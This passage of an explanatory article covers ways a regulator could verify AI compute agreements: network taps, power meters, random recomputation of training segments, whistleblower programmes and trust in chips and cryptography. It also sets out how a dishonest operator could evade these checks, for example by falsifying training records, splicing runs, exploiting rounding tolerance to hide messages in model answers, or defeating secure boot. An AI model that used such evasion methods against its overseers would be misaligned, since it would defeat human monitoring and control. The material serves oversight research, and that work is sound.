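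200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 2.3 days to leave the building. This worst case assumes that the cluster is fully busy and the operator controls every answer. A short result, such as the answer to a research question, could leak through a much narrower channel. The design also fails if the operator can send data another way, such as by a hidden radio link, so somebody has to monitor the building.

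The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but they had not built one when they published in June 2026. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They point to existing equipment that performs similar tasks at full speed.

### Power meters

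A meter that the regulator controls needs no cooperation from the host or the chip, but somebody has to convert its readings into operations:

operations = energy × operations per joule

If 10,000 chips draw an average of 600 watts each for 30 days, they use about 1.56 × 10^13 joules. At 6.7 × 10^11 operations per joule, this comes to 1.04 × 10^25 operations, the same as in the earlier training example. But if the chips are 10% more efficient than the regulator assumes, the operator can perform another 10^24 operations that this estimate would miss.

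Efficiency is hard to determine that precisely. Baker and colleagues explain that it depends on the type of calculation, the chip's clock speed and the cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, even the time of day changed the chips' output by 1% to 2%.

Chips also repeat some calculations during training because recalculating a result can be faster than fetching a stored one. The repeats use energy without advancing the training. An operator could claim more repeats than its chips performed and use the difference for hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how many repeats an operator may claim, although a strict limit would slow training for honest operators.

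A meter on every chip would give the smallest errors but require millions of meters. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Inspectors would also have to look for unmetered cables and backup generators. Meters therefore suit rules that allow a fairly large margin of error.

A measurement can be nearly ready to use and still not be useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates monitoring network bandwidth inside servers as medium in feasibility and less than a year away. But it describes this method as unlikely to distinguish training from inference, because both spread work across neighbouring chips.

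### Repeating randomly chosen parts of a run

Meters and taps can show that a cluster was busy. To check what a declared training run computed, a regulator can repeat parts of it on a machine that the operator doesn't control:

1. During the run, the operator saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals. It gives the regulator hashes of these copies, the data and the code.
2. After receiving the hashes, the regulator chooses segments of the run at random.
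3. For each segment, the trusted machine loads the weights from the start, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the weights at the end.

The order is essential. An operator that knew the choice in advance would need to make only those segments honest.

If 2% of the segments are false and the regulator checks 150, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

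The number of checks needed to find a false segment depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the length of the run. If the 7.2 million chip-hours of the 10,000-chip month are divided into 10,000 equal segments, checking 150 of them takes 108,000 chip-hours, or 1.5% of the original computing. A trusted cluster of 100 similar chips would need 45 days to do this. If only 0.1% of the segments were false, the same 150 checks would have a 14% chance of finding one.

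Checking only a sample of segments can miss frauds that need very few false ones. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which an operator joins the records of two different runs and presents them as one. Only the segment at the join is false, and checking 150 of 10,000 segments would find it just 1.5% of the time. The remedy is to run a low-compute test on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in how much the weights change.

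An operator might also construct records that pass recomputation without having trained the model as claimed. For example, the "training" code could copy finished weights out of the data. Requiring random starting weights and a random order for the training data makes such records harder to construct. Random ordering doesn't work when the model generates its own training data as it learns. Researchers have tested these defences only on a limited scale.

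Recomputation removes the operator's whole server from the trusted computing base, because the regulator needs no attestation report from that server. It adds the trusted cluster and the rule for deciding whether two results match. Recomputation covers only declared work, so an operator could pass every check while training a second model it never declared.

### Why honest results differ slightly

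Two honest computers can get different results from the same training step because they round numbers and may add them in different orders. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

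AI chips add millions of numbers in an order that can change. *DiFR* (2025) explains that, when a model answers questions, the order often depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) adds that Nvidia doesn't specify some details of how its chips round and add. Small differences in rounding can build up over a whole training run and produce different weights.

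One solution is to accept any result within a set tolerance. In tests reported in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), errors grew with the length of the recomputed segment but stayed well within an acceptable range. Short segments therefore allow a tighter tolerance, but the operator has to compute hashes more often. *TAO* (2025) instead sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the model. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation would need no trusted machine, but *TAO* reports that they are orders of magnitude too slow for realistic models.

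Any tolerance for rounding differences gives a dishonest operator some room to cheat, for example by hiding messages in a model's answers. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, eliminated these differences by recording enough about how the software had grouped and processed the requests. His emulator reproduced inference exactly for several types of Nvidia GPU without needing the same hardware. The rounding errors then become evidence of which hardware and software produced a result.

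This work covers inference, and training is a larger problem. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating an AI chip takes around 10,000 times as much computing as using the real one. At that rate, emulating 1.5% of a training run would take 150 times as much computing as the run itself. A regulator would probably need the same type of chip as the operator and a rule requiring training software to give repeatable results. Such a rule is feasible for at least some developers, since Google trained its first Gemini model on fully repeatable infrastructure.

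### Inspections, chip counts and whistleblowers

Only a search outside the declared work can find an undeclared cluster. Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory. Baker and colleagues also borrow the nuclear inspectors' practice of visiting a site during construction to check for hidden rooms. Satellite images may reveal other data centres, but not one that is underground or disguised as another kind of building.

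These methods rely on honest inspectors, access to sites and an accurate count of the chips that factories have produced. They involve no software on the operator's machines.

Large projects also involve many people who might report a violation. Published credits list 85 core contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 222 for Llama 3 and 712 for Gemini. If each participant in a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 57% with 85 participants and under 10% with ten. Real decisions aren't independent, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, so an operator would try to keep the group small and loyal. Automation also helps the operator by reducing the number of engineers a project needs.

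A state could monitor its citizens' phones and computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person visits. The operator would have to send all relevant employees to an office that the regulator controls. If all visits were the same length, nobody outside could tell who had reported something. Employees could also read the declarations about their own work and point out false ones. Such programmes need little new technology, but it is unknown how well they would work against a determined state.

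### How the six layers fail

Baker and colleagues organise these methods into six layers. Each layer is meant to check every claim in their framework by itself, from the accuracy of declared jobs to the absence of hidden clusters.

| Layer | What a dishonest host could do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Falsify several kinds of evidence at once if it can subvert the chip's firmware or keys | Basic versions exist; secure ones may require replacing chips |
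| Network taps | Encrypt or disguise the traffic, but not switch off the taps | Taps and methods of analysis need development |
| Power and other sensors, with recomputation | Supply false records, which recomputation may expose | Sensors can fit existing servers; tests against false records need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Nothing directly | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Nothing directly | Could start with little preparation |
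| National intelligence | Mislead agencies that rely on hacked computer records | Already exists |

The on-chip layer is the most exposed to a single failure. Its certificates, safety tests and check for missing jobs all depend on secure boot, so an operator who defeated secure boot could falsify all three. Taps and sensors would still collect data, but both depend on sealed equipment, inspectors and perhaps the same trusted cluster, so one corrupt inspector could compromise both. The three layers based on people could all fail if a small, loyal group kept the secret.

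Suppose taps and sensors would each miss a hidden run 20% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it 4% of the time. But if there is also a 10% chance that a corrupt inspector has disabled both, the chance that both miss it rises to

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 13.6%

A regulator would therefore gain more from having different people guard the two systems than from modestly improving either one.

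Baker and colleagues describe readiness qualitatively, without lead times in years. They would develop and pilot the designs, then have expert attackers test them before manufacturing them in quantity. The methods based on people could operate in the meantime. Ansari cites an estimate of up to eight years in total for on-chip mechanisms, which suggests that the wait could be long.

### Secrecy and new points of attack

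An AI company has good reason to resist recomputation, because it requires the company's weights, data and code. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster that the company and the regulator secure together. The regulator would supply and protect the machines, and the company would control everything that left the room. If the cluster outputs only a yes or no, nobody can steal a model through that output. But a regulator that gets an unexpected "no" will want details, and even a few kilobytes could hold a valuable algorithm. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually investigate in detail, since the two sides could erase an agent's memory afterwards.

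Checks on inference also require the operator to keep customers' questions and answers. Storing them would add only about 0.01% to the cost of computing, but customers may object. The operator could delete the data within days if no discrepancies appeared, or large customers could keep their own records.

Any device added for verification could also be used for spying or sabotage. A tap could contain a hidden transmitter, and a guarantee processor that can block forbidden work could also shut down a rival's data centre. Operators could insist on published designs, take apart a random sample of devices, and keep the rest off the internet so that the regulator couldn't send them all a command at once. A splitter or meter that only observes is less dangerous than a processor that can stop the chip, but it can't enforce anything.

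### Trust in the chipmaker

Moving trust from the host to the chip helps only if the regulator trusts whoever designed and made the chip. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem for TEEs in AI governance is that hardware is hard to audit.

Baker and colleagues describe how an inspector could check that a chip matches its published design. A laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope, and compares the images with the design. This destroys the chip, so inspectors could test only a sample. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, though a laboratory could save time by examining a different layer on each of many copies. A perfect match would show only that the factory had followed the design, so somebody would still have to search the design for deliberate flaws. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that concluded that no single technique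 gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

This is the best argument for passive splitters and for recomputation on several makers' chips. Splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, and chips from different makers are unlikely to share a hidden flaw that produces the same false result.

### Replacing broken cryptography

Nearly all these designs use digital signatures or hashes, so a mathematical weakness in one widely used algorithm could undermine many of them.

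A broken signature algorithm would be worse than a stolen key. TEE.fail lets an attacker misuse keys from machines they have physically accessed, and the manufacturer can revoke those keys once somebody discovers the theft. If an attacker could calculate secret keys from public ones, every chip using the algorithm would be vulnerable, even those the attacker had never touched. The attacker might also be able to sign false firmware that the ROM would accept.

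An update can switch software on an ordinary server to a new algorithm. A root of trust is harder to change because, as MacDonald and colleagues explain, the public key used to check its firmware is stored in ROM, fuses or other memory that can't be rewritten. If the ROM contains only one signature algorithm, no update can add another to that first check.

Issuing new attestation keys is also difficult because the manufacturer has to know that a request comes from a genuine chip, and normally the chip proves this with its old key. Once attackers can forge signatures from old keys, they can request new ones too. The manufacturer would have to finish the replacement before anyone could exploit the weakness, or have inspectors visit each chip.

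New chips could reduce this risk by requiring both firmware and reports to carry two signatures from unrelated algorithms, at least one designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker would then have to break both algorithms, but the signatures would be larger and the chips would need more permanent code, which might contain bugs. A regulator can also have an outside party timestamp the hashes of already collected reports now, while the algorithms are still sound. If someone breaks a signature algorithm in 2028, a timestamp from 2026 will still show that a report existed before the break, provided the timestamp's own cryptography has not been broken.
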